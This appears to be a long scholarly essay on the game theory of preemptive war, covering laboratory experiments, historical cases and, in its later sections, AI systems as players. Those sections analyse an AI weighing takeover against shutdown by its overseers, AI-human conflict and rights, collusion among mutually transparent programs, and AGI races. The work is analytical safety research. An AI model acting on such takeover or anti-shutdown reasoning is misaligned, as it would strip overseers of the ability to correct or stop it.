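It is hard to learn from history whether a government that expects an attack will hurry to strike or back off, because leaders seldom give an honest account of their fears and no two wars differ in only one respect. Experimenters can put people in a similar position, pay them according to the result, and change one feature at a time. In *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, a survey of such experiments, Abbink regards historical and laboratory data as complementary. Historical data are realistic but full of confounding detail, while laboratory data are clean but come from an artificial setting, usually with students as players.

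### Attacks that earn nothing

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which neither player can make money by attacking. Two strangers each start with 1,500 yen and see a button on a computer screen. If neither presses it within 60 seconds, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and the ability to press. Π is therefore 1,500, F is 1,400 and S is 500. If both rush to press and are equally fast, each has an even chance of being first, so W is 950.

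A player might still press out of spite, to finish ahead of the other, or out of fear that the other will press. To separate the two motives, Simunovic and colleagues also ran a version in which only one player could press, so that player could act on spite but had no attack to fear. Half of the players pressed in the standard version, but only one of 26 did in the one-sided version, so fear explains almost all the attacks.

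In a second study, the researchers sorted 132 players into groups with no history or purpose to see whether they would attack outsiders more readily. The overall attack rate was 30 per cent, and almost the same against outsiders (32 per cent) as against members of a player's own group (29 per cent).

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University, lowering the starting sum to 1,000 yen and the victim's loss to 500. This time 19 per cent pressed, and again it made no difference whether the opponent belonged to the same group. When the players later rated how satisfied they would be with each outcome, 157 preferred mutual restraint to a successful attack, and only five preferred the attack. Half of the 34 attackers were among those who preferred restraint. Attackers also reported more worry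 that the other player would press first, at 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 3.7 for the rest. Because the players gave these answers after the game, some may have been justifying what they had done.

The 2017 study suggests that people attack less when they have less to lose from being attacked, as the models of strategic risk predict. But the comparison is between separate studies, and a third study complicates it. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) gave each player 500 yen, and a player who was attacked lost 400. About 40 per cent of players pressed the button in one-on-one games. The table gives the payoffs in yen, with W calculated for two equally fast players.

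| Study | Π | F | W | S | Critical probability | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study | 1,500 | 1,400 | 950 | 500 | 0.18 | 50% |
| 2013, second study | 1,500 | 1,400 | 950 | 500 | 0.18 | 30% |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 500 | 0.33 | 19% |
| 2016, one against one | 500 | 400 | 250 | 100 | 0.40 | about 40% |

If players cared only about money and had similar expectations of each other, attacks should become rarer as the critical probability rises. Attacks were rarer in the 2017 study than in the 2013 study, as this predicts, but players in the 2016 study had the least reason to attack and did so about twice as often as those in the 2017 study. The attack rates fit better with the share of the money that a victim lost, which was half in 2017, two thirds in 2013 and four fifths in 2016. However, the studies also differed in other ways. In 2016, for example,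 players had five minutes to think before the button appeared. The 2017 study calls for an experiment that varies only the damage.

The table also shows how fear can justify itself. In the first 2013 study, half of the players attacked, so a player could expect 1,000 yen on average from holding back and 1,175 from attacking. Attacking was the better choice only because so many others attacked. In 2017, holding back was worth about 900 yen and attacking about 860, so attackers earned slightly less on average by acting on a fear that was usually mistaken. Both results are consistent with a game that has two equilibria, in which players cannot know beforehand which one the others expect.

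Mifune and colleagues had 399 participants because they also wanted to know how groups behave. Some participants played in groups of three, which could talk privately and had to reach one decision, against either a single person or another group of three. Earlier research had found that people expect groups to be more aggressive than individuals, so the experimenters predicted more attacks on groups. But attack rates were about the same when individuals faced individuals, individuals faced groups, and groups faced groups. Groups facing one person attacked about twice as often.

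The payoffs per person were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the difference. One suggestion is that the group had more to lose in total, 1,200 yen against 400. Another is that its members expected a lone opponent to be frightened and therefore dangerous. They would then have struck because they feared the other side's fear, which is Schelling's original worry. The experimenters did not ask the groups what they expected, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

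In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk conclude from another laboratory experiment that defensive intentions motivate both retaliation and preemptive attacks between groups. But people do not seem to need a hostile stereotype to fear attack, since players of the button game attacked members of their own group about as often as outsiders.

### Many rounds and a ruinous strike

Players who have only one minute to decide whether to press a button have no time to build trust. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) instead describes an experiment in which two players earn money over many rounds. In any round, either player can "deactivate" the other, who then loses all previous earnings, earns far less from then on, and can never strike back. The attacker gains no money but is safe for the rest of the game.

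The experiment used four treatments to separate spite, the fear of another's spite, and trust. Abbink and de Haan found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. Fear led as many as 80 per cent of players to strike in this game, compared with 19 to 50 per cent in the button game. Some of this gap may come from the longer exposure to danger, since a player who strikes in the first round removes a threat that would otherwise last for the whole game.

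In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and put them in fixed pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could spend one dollar on a "rocket" that became usable in the next round. In any round, a player could pay 1.50 dollars to strike.

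A strike hit only the other player if the attacker had more rockets, both players if they had equally many, and only the attacker if it had fewer. A player who was hit lost all lottery earnings so far, earned a tenth of the normal amount afterwards and could not strike again.

The players behaved very differently from people who care only about their own money. Such people would buy no rockets and never strike. They would not strike in the last round, because a strike then costs money and brings none. Rockets are therefore useless in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the start.

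| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45%) | A$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | A$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | A$3.27 |

When rockets were visible and both players started equal, the players in 12 pairs matched each other rocket for rocket and neither struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Thirteen of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as one player had a lead. When one player began half a rocket ahead, nine leaders struck in the first round, before the other player had done anything.

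These strikes resemble preventive attacks more than preemptive ones. A player with fewer rockets would only destroy itself by striking, so the leader is in no danger in the current round, but the other player may catch up. The leader can prevent this by buying a rocket every round, but after two rounds this costs more than a strike. Such a leader still acts out of fear, though not because of the preemptive incentive W − S in the basic game. In a questionnaire, 82 per cent of those who bought rockets in the first two versions said they wanted insurance against being hit, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to hit others.

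Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that clear superiority may be safer than equality. In the version of the experiment with a half-rocket lead, seven of the nine peaceful pairs stayed at least one and a half rockets apart, and 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was half a rocket. A wide gap was therefore safer than a narrow one, but so was equality, because a half-rocket lead in this game lets a player strike without risk. The players chose the gaps themselves, so wide gaps may have looked safer partly because more peaceful pairs chose them.

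Secrecy had a larger effect. When players could not see each other's rockets, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, and none of these pairs had a strike. All three strikes in the hidden version hit both players, and one of the attackers later called the strike a mistake. A possible counterattack deterred almost as well as a real one. Meirowitz and Sartori had argued that states gain from hiding their strength but risk war by doing so. In this experiment, the players did not choose secrecy, and it made peace more likely.

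Trade reduced strikes, as the exit game predicts, because it makes peace worth more. In the last version, the players could bargain over seven dollars in each round, as long as neither had been hit. Most agreed to split the money equally, and the share of pairs in which a strike occurred fell from 70 to 27 per cent. Evidence from real wars is less clear. Abbink and colleagues point out that the European powers traded heavily with each other before 1914, and that some statistical studies have found that trade reduces war while others have found that it increases it.

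The arms race experiment does not test whether more destructive weapons raise the number of attacks. A strike did the same near-total damage in every version, and extra rockets determined who was hit but not how badly. Abbink and colleagues suggest that later research let destructive power grow with the stock of weapons.

### Does the victim's payoff matter?

The claim that greater destruction can endanger peace assumes that S, the payoff of being attacked first, affects whether people keep the peace. Under common knowledge it should not, because people who are sure of peace never receive S. Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma can test this directly by lowering S without changing anything that matters under common knowledge.

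With payoffs scaled as in Chassang and Takahashi, a player gets 1 per period from peace, 0 from mutual attack, b from attacking alone and −c from being attacked while peaceful. In the laboratory, a computer ends the game after each round with a fixed probability, and the probability that it continues serves as the discount factor δ. Suppose that b is 1.5 and δ is 0.6. If players answer any attack with permanent war, an attacker gains 0.5 now and loses future gains worth 1.5, so peace is an equilibrium whatever c is. For peace to be risk-dominant, the future gains must exceed (b − 1) + c. This sum is 1 when c is 0.5, so peace is risk-dominant, but it rises to 2.5 when c is 2, and peace is then no longer risk-dominant.

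Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo reached this condition by another route in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011). They derived a minimum δ from properties that a reasonable rule for choosing between equilibria should have, without assuming private errors. In the example, this minimum is 0.5 when c is 0.5 and 0.71 when c is 2, while the standard minimum is 0.33 in both cases. They then ran experiments with different payoffs and found that cooperation followed their minimum, which depends on the victim's payoff, more closely than the standard one.

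Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled data from many such experiments in a survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). They measured how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. This required confidence is one minus the critical probability, so in the example it is 1/3 when c is 0.5 and 2/3 when c is 2. When it was above one half, few players cooperated even after much practice, although cooperation was often an equilibrium. Below one half, cooperation became more common as the required confidence fell. But many players still defected in games where cooperation was risk-dominant, so meeting that condition does not guarantee peace.

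This is the strongest laboratory support for the view of Chassang and Padró i Miquel that fear of betrayal limits cooperation. It supports the condition they derived, but not their assumption that each side observes the payoffs with private error, since players in these experiments usually know all the payoffs exactly but don't know how the other will play. The players also learn from many games with changing partners, while governments get few chances to learn what happens after a surprise attack.

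Experiments with coordination games support the same conclusion. In the literature that Khan reviews, Schmidt and colleagues (2003) changed the payoffs of such games and found that people responded to changes in risk dominance but not to how much better the good equilibrium was. Van Huyck and colleagues (1990) found that large groups almost never kept to the best equilibrium, because some members thought it too risky. Clark and colleagues (2001) found that people who failed to reach the best equilibrium in a single game could reach it in repeated play, where they used their early choices to show what they meant to do later.

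### Private and public information

A direct test of global games has to vary what people know as well as what they earn. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) used a game modelled on a speculative currency attack, in which attacking pays only if enough others attack too. In some sessions everyone saw the state of the economy, and in others each person saw a private estimate of it that contained some error.

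With private information, people attacked when their signal passed a cutoff close to the one the theory predicts, and the cutoff moved in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed. With public information, people also used cutoffs, but these were further from the theory's prediction and closer to the equilibrium with the highest payoffs for the players. That equilibrium is a joint attack in a currency game, because the speculators profit from it, but it is peace in the stag hunt, so the result suggests that shared information should make peace a little easier to keep.

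The difference between the sessions with public and private information was small, however. In theory, public information brings back multiple equilibria, so behaviour should be harder to predict. Heinemann and colleagues found that the point at which people coordinated was about equally predictable in both. The global-game cutoff is a fair guide to what people do, but common knowledge seems to change behaviour much less than the theory implies. People may be unsure what others will do even when they all see the same number.

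People also need practice to reach the predicted cutoff. Cabrales and colleagues (2007), whom Khan also reviews, used a game with private signals in which step-by-step elimination of dominated strategies leaves only one outcome. On average their players reached it, but they took about 50 rounds in the basic version. Governments in a crisis get no such practice, so the theory may describe experienced rivals better than new ones.

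Khan's own experiment gave less support to Baliga and Sjöström's fear spiral. The model predicts that all players will build weapons when the multiplier condition holds, but only 65 per cent did, not significantly more than the 55 per cent who built them when it failed. Fear was common in both groups, but the elimination argument requires it to spread to everyone. Players who stop reasoning after two or three steps may not get far enough to see that building is their best choice.

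Messages had a much larger effect. In each of the two groups that could exchange free-form messages before choosing, only three of 40 people (7.5 per cent) built weapons, whether or not the multiplier condition held. Baliga and Sjöström needed an elaborate code of Hawks and Doves to explain how talk could help at all, but the students apparently managed with ordinary promises. Strangers on the same campus may find it harder to break a promise than rival governments do. The students also had little at stake, earning an average of only about seven pounds each on top of a fee for turning up.

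### Making war more costly

One experiment does vary the cost of war, but in a game without fear of attack. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had a rising player and a declining player bargain over two equal prizes, one after the other. At each stage the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights for both prizes. The rising player's chance of winning a fight goes up between the stages, but it cannot attack, which rules out preemption.

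Let each prize be worth 1, let P be the declining player's chance of winning at the first stage, and let C be the cost of fighting to each side. An early war is worth 2P − C to the declining player. If P is 0.8 and C is 0.2, an early war is worth 1.4, more than the whole first prize. The rising player can promise a share of the second prize, but has no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, so in theory war is certain. If C is 0.7, an early war is worth 0.9, and an offer of 0.9 of the first prize is enough to prevent it.

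The line between peace and war was much less sharp in the laboratory. Wars were less frequent when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising player could commit to its second offer, and communication and repeated play also reduced them. War almost disappeared when fighting costs were very high and the first offer was as large as possible, and it was more frequent when costs were low.

This agrees with the standard case for deterrence, and also with Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who expect destruction to deter attacks motivated only by greed or calculation. More surprisingly, they predict that weapons that hurt victims much more than attackers can make attacks more frequent. A fair test would raise only the victim's loss in the button game or the first-strike game and see whether attacks increase. The experiments on repeated play make an increase likely, and the comparison between the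 2013 and 2017 button games hints at one, but neither shows whether the prediction holds for a ruinous first strike.

### Reiter's count

If fear of being attacked first were a common cause of war, there should be many preemptive wars in history. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked for them in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). Among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found three that began mainly because the attacker expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He found other motives even in these three.

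The Chinese case began when American-led forces crossed into North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border. The government in Beijing sent its army across the Yalu river in October 1950, partly because it feared that those forces would not stop at the border and partly to save a communist neighbour.

The 1967 war comes closest to the basic game. In May, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Striking first against parked aircraft gave a very large advantage, and an air force that waited could lose everything, so W − S was very large. Historians still dispute whether Egypt intended to attack, but the theory assumes only that a frightened government acts on its estimate of the danger.

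Six years later, Israel faced the same choice and chose not to strike first. On 6 October 1973, its leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. The chief of staff asked for a preemptive air strike, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, mainly because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it seemed to have started the war. Egypt and Syria then attacked, and Israel suffered heavy losses in the opening days.

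In the notation of the basic game, she judged that S with American help was better than W without it, so the preemptive incentive was negative even though striking first had a large military advantage. Such political penalties may explain much of Reiter's result. Many rivalries that look like stag hunts on military grounds may not be, once we account for how allies and voters would punish a government that strikes first.

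### What the count leaves out

The most common reply to Reiter is that a count of wars omits the crises that ended without one. If a hundred pairs of frightened rivals each had a one in ten chance of war, about ten preemptive wars would occur, and the count would leave out the other ninety or so cases, which were just as dangerous. To measure how dangerous first-strike advantages are, one would have to compare how often crises with them and crises without them ended in war.

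In 1983, a warning system of the kind Schelling had worried about showed the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov five American missiles. He decided that it was a false alarm and did not pass the report on, a decision he later described as a guess. According to Abbink and colleagues, this averted a nuclear war, though nobody can know what his superiors would have done with the report. Because the episode was a near miss, a count of wars leaves it out.

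The reply has a weakness, because deterred crises are also evidence of restraint. If frightened governments usually hold back, then either their estimates of the danger rarely pass the critical probability, or the critical probability is higher than it looks. People who fear first-strike advantages can cite Petrov's false alarm in 1983, but Reiter's supporters can answer that no such alarm led to war. The theory is hard to refute if its supporters count both war and restraint as evidence for it.

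Fear can also make a rivalry expensive for decades without starting a war. The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them at their peak in 1986, and American defence spending reached 9.1 per cent of national income in 1967. In the arms race experiment, the pairs that stayed at peace with visible rockets spent more than ten of a possible twelve dollars per player on weapons they never used. A historian who looked only for strikes would miss this cost and count these pairs as a success.

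Mobilisation is another such channel. A government that fears an attack may call up its reserves and move troops to the border, which frightens its neighbour into doing the same. If war follows, a historian may date it from an ultimatum or a border clash and attribute it to the original quarrel. This is what we would expect from the exit game, where fear raises the cutoff below which two groups fight, but the fighting starts in a bad year, when peace is worth less than usual. Historians can see the bad year in the records but not the raised cutoff. Reiter's method is well suited to finding attackers who struck because they expected to be attacked imminently, but less suited to finding wars that the same quarrel would not have caused if the rivals had been less afraid.

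His list also covers only wars between states, not the fighting between neighbouring armed groups that Chassang and Padró i Miquel try to explain. States with large territories, allies and standing armies can absorb a first strike more easily than a village can, so the rarity of preemptive wars between states is weak evidence that preemption is rare in civil wars.

Fear of facing a stronger enemy later, the preventive motive, appears to have been a more common cause of wars between great powers than fear of an imminent attack. Abbink, Dong and Huang cite Graham Allison's study of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Allison chose the cases himself, and not all 12 wars began as preventive attacks, but the historical evidence is still stronger for preventive motives than for preemptive ones.

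### The attacks on Iran

Governments have reason to call a preventive attack preemptive, because many people accept self-defence against an imminent attack and far fewer accept a war against a future danger. Israel's defence minister called the air attack on Iran that began on 13 June 2025 preemptive, but the main danger Israel named was that Iran would build nuclear weapons. The United States joined nine days later by bombing three nuclear sites. Israel's attack was preventive, like the one on the Iraqi reactor in 1981, because its purpose did not depend on an Iranian strike being imminent.

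The same test applies to the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. It was preemptive only if they believed that Iran was about to attack and they wanted to strike first. An attack meant to destroy a nuclear programme or a missile force before it grows is preventive, even if the missiles already exist. Expecting Iran to hit back once the campaign starts does not make the war preemptive either, because the attackers must expect an attack that Iran would have made anyway. The 2026 war therefore also looks preventive, and only evidence that Iran was preparing its own attack would change that.

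Neither war therefore adds a clear case to Reiter's three, but both may have increased the fear that drives preemption. Iran has now suffered two large surprise attacks, which gives its government good reason to think another is more likely and to set a lower threshold for striking first.

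## Models with artificial agents as players

Armed forces are automating warning, targeting and planning, and some researchers expect AI systems to become parties to conflicts. Models of strategic risk can describe such players because they assume only that a player compares payoffs. But automation may change the gains and losses from a surprise attack, how long a player has to check a warning, how much of its information is private, and whether it can commit to a policy that others can inspect. Writers on AI and war have made these claims in words. The calculations below express the claims in the formulas of the basic game and related games, and do not appear in those writers' work.

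### Faster weapons and shorter warnings

Fast, numerous autonomous weapons could knock out an enemy's command systems, and perhaps its nuclear weapons, before it can retaliate, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note the worry that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. They also cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. But they think even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

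The exit game supports that last point, since players act on the payoffs they believe in. If both sides believe that S is 15 instead of 30, F + W − S rises from 70 to 85. That exceeds the peace payoff of 80, so peace fails even if the new weapons would not have worked. S could also rise, because software can keep copies of itself where an attacker cannot reach them and so may lose less in a surprise attack. With S at 38, a player would strike only if it thought an attack more than 90 per cent likely.

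Automation also leaves less time for decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that armed forces relying on AI for early warning may lose the kind of human judgement that has stopped past escalations, as Petrov's did in 1983.

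Time to check an alarm can prevent most mistaken strikes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that half of all alarms are real and that S is 0, so a player strikes when it thinks the chance of attack is above 1/3. Without time to check, it strikes at every alarm. With time, it can run a check that confirms nine in ten real attacks and one in ten false ones. An alarm that fails the check has only a 10 per cent chance of being real, so the player holds back and avoids nine in ten of its strikes on a peaceful opponent. Software might run the check faster than a person could, so automation does not have to remove the check.

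Speed can also turn a sequential game, in which one side sees the other's move before choosing, into a simultaneous one. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, this change makes peace harder to keep unless players often misread each other's moves.

AI may increase or reduce private information. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects AI to make rivals harder to assess, because people struggle to measure its capabilities or interpret its workings, and because AIs and humans analyse information differently. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI as they count missiles, so governments will disagree about who is stronger. In a global game, disagreement makes war more likely if each side thinks the other is probably more pessimistic. If two governments instead buy the same model and feed it the same satellite pictures, both receive the same mistakes.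 Their information is then close to public, and peace and war can both be equilibria again.

Machines may also make threats and promises easier to believe. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But a machine that retaliates on weak evidence would still make the mistake that Baliga and colleagues warn against in their work on attribution. Rendall and colleagues think that advanced AI might let states make binding commitments, for cooperation as well as coercion.

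### Players that read each other's code

The clearest model of such a commitment is program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing an action. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain how this allows cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz's program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so if one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects.

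Requiring an exact copy is brittle, since two programs that behave identically may differ by one character. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") instead cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two DupocBots cooperate if the search is long enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that "a proof of this statement would make it true", it can prove the statement. Here a short enough proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have checked the theory by computer, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot.

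Such a program can help prevent fear-driven attack because it never receives S. One version stays peaceful only if it can prove that the other program will. In the basic game it gets 80 against a peaceful program or another conditional one, whereas a program that always attacks gets 60 against the first and 40 against the second. Against an attacker, both get 40. The conditional program therefore never does worse than the attacker, so its owner can offer peace however likely an attack seems. Attack on both sides is still an equilibrium, since Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which neither player randomises survives, but a player loses nothing by switching from attack to the conditional program.

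All this depends on a rival running the program it shows, and on the reader understanding that program. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing code was so fragile that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. Language models have since become better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) finds that they write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

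Programs may not need to read each other perfectly. Suppose that S is 0 and that a conditional program mistakes an attacker for a peaceful program one time in ten. Against an attacker, its owner then does only 4 worse on average than by attacking, instead of 40 worse. Attacking another conditional program yields 42 on average, compared with 80 from peace. The critical probability rises from 1/3 to about 0.9.

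Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency more generally, by giving each program only a probabilistic belief about its opponent. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs multiply. They regard this as a danger, since AI systems meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude against the people relying on them.

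### An AI and its overseers

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applies the logic of preemption to an AI whose overseers may switch it off. The AI earns 1 in every step in which it runs. While the overseers are in control, they shut it down with probability h per step, after which it earns nothing. It can also seize control, which costs it C and one step's earnings, always succeeds, and removes the danger for good. In the notation of the basic game,

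Π = 1/(1 − δ(1 − h)) and F = δ/(1 − δ) − C.

If δ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown, h, is 1 per cent, then Π is 50.25 and F is 99 − C. The AI gains by seizing control whenever the cost, C, is less than 48.75 steps of earnings. For a less patient AI, with δ at 0.9 and h at 10 per cent, the cost would have to be less than 3.74 steps.

The overseers choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. Saklakov concludes that peace cannot be an equilibrium if the AI loses nothing by seizing control, because the overseers foresee the attack and shut it down. If the AI would lose something by seizing control, the game becomes an assurance game (a stag hunt), and peace is possible.

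The predatory incentive depends heavily on the assumption that takeover always succeeds. If C is 1 and half of all attempts fail and end in shutdown, F falls from 98 to 48.5. This is slightly less than the AI would get by cooperating, so the predatory incentive disappears.

Saklakov also assumes that the AI's incentives are common knowledge, which removes strategic risk. The paper nevertheless concludes that overseers may, on suspicion alone, strike an AI that wants peace. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem, because nobody in the model has reason for suspicion. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that checking whether a complex AI has an incentive to attack may be computationally intractable.

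Strategic risk makes the condition for peace stricter. Suppose C is 60, so the AI loses 11.25 by turning on overseers who trust it, and suppose its takeover succeeds four times in five if both sides move at once. W is then 19.2, while S, the payoff to an AI that waits and loses everything, is 0. Suppose also that the overseers have the payoffs of the basic game with S = 0, so they lose 20 by shutting down a cooperative AI and 40 by trusting a hostile one. In the peace condition for unequal groups, the product of the losses from attacking a peaceful opponent is then 225 and the product of the preemptive incentives is 768, so the two sides fight even though each would prefer peace. Peace would require C to be above about 69, instead of 48.75.

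Fear can also lead to conflict through the chance of shutdown. Saklakov holds this chance fixed, but notes that an AI expecting an imminent attack would have more reason to fight. With C at 60, a rise in the chance from 1 to 1.6 per cent per step makes seizing control worthwhile for the AI. Overseers who became slightly more nervous, and so more likely to shut the AI down, could therefore give it a reason to seize control.

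### Rights for AI as a way out

The law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also expect conflict by default, but from different payoffs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), humans and a partly misaligned AI, one with some goals that humans do not share, each get 3,000 if neither attacks, where attacking means permanently disabling the other side. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, with a predatory incentive of 2,000 and a preemptive incentive of 1,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that today's law makes attack likely because a company may delete or retrain an AI that it owns, and the AI can foresee this.

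A promise not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be deleted would not reliably keep the peace either. Such a right can make obeying better for an AI than rebelling, but the AI's gain comes at humans' expense. With the payoffs above, humans can give up enough to make obedience worthwhile and still prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. If a lone attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer achieves both. The AI may also doubt that humans would long honour a right that leaves them worse off.

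Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Humans and AIs could then trade, for example computing power for a new vaccine, in deals small enough for courts to enforce. In their example each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades the total exceeds the 5,000 that a successful attack is worth.

They describe cooperation as the dominant strategy in this new game, but their payoffs do not support this. Against an attacker, a player still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by continuing to trade. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The rights remove the predatory incentive to attack but do not change the preemptive one.

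| Expected trades | Π | F − Π | Critical probability | Can peace last under common knowledge? | Under strategic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 4,800 | +200 | – | no | no |
| 1,667 | 5,001 | −1 | 0.001 | yes | no |
| 2,100 | 6,300 | −1,300 | 0.57 | yes | yes |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | −7,000 | 0.88 | yes | yes |

At 1,667 trades, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion of attack is enough to justify striking first. Under strategic risk, the total must exceed 6,000, which takes just over 2,000 trades.

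Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which they say would in general only increase the number of trades needed. But endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which stays below 5,000 unless δ is above 0.9994 per trade. For less patient players, no number of trades of this size would be enough, though larger trades could be. The argument also depends on humans continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this might last a long time, even if AIs become better at every task, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on everything.

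### The race to build AGI

Rivals can also rush to move first without any fear of attack. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any human cognitive task. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize. If the system turns out to be misaligned, the disaster harms both sides equally, whoever built it.

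Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has an even chance of being safe. If a disaster costs each side 200, deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 on average and coming second is worth −100, so deploying first is better by 40. If a disaster costs 2,000, the payoffs are −960 and −1,000, and the difference is still 40. The cost of the disaster cancels out, so it doesn't deter either side, however large it is. With these chances, a state prefers to go first whenever the prize is above 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 220, or above 2,020 if a disaster costs 2,000. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region".

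Here a state that holds back still suffers the disaster if its rival's system fails, whereas in nuclear deterrence a state avoids retaliation by not striking first.

The two sides race because they want the prize. If it were worth nothing, deploying first would be worth −110 and coming second −100, so neither side would deploy. In the basic game, by contrast, the players strike only out of fear.

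Tan's result assumes that somebody will deploy. If both sides could hold back and get 0, the game would be a stag hunt. Deploying first at −60 would be a poor choice, and a worse disaster would deter it more strongly. Tan cites a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which restraint is stable when the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, and replies that it describes the period before a race begins. Deterrence therefore depends on whether each state still believes that its rival might stop.

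Fear becomes a motive for deploying first if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance. If a disaster means a loss of 200, deploying first seems to reduce the state's expected loss by 20, which is more than the cost of deployment. The state would therefore deploy even if the system had no other value to it, and a worse disaster would strengthen its incentive to do so.

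Tan considers two ways to stop the race. The first is to make any state that deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, or 400 in the example. No government could post that much if the disaster were global ruin, though smaller deposits would still discourage deployment. The second is to promise the loser a share of the prize, about 48 per cent in the example. Either would raise the smallest prize that would start a race from 20 to 420, the point at which the two sides together gain from deployment. Monitoring helps while both sides are far from success, but news that a rival has nearly finished can set off a final rush.

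A state that expects to lose the race might also launch a preventive attack on the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could lower this risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. Reassurance is hard because a country's promises may no longer bind it once it is much stronger, and its aims may change with its power. But a rival also has to believe that AI can make a country dominant enough to pose such a threat, that the United States will gain that dominance, and that it would abuse it. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, the probability of all three is only one in eight.

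### Attackers nobody has seen

All these models have a fixed list of players, but an agent on an open computer network may not know who else is there. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026) drops the assumption that the list is complete. The best-known version of the problem is the "dark forest" of Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, in which a civilisation that detects another does best to destroy it at once. Dam's agent wants only to survive as long as possible. It has found one other agent and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither.

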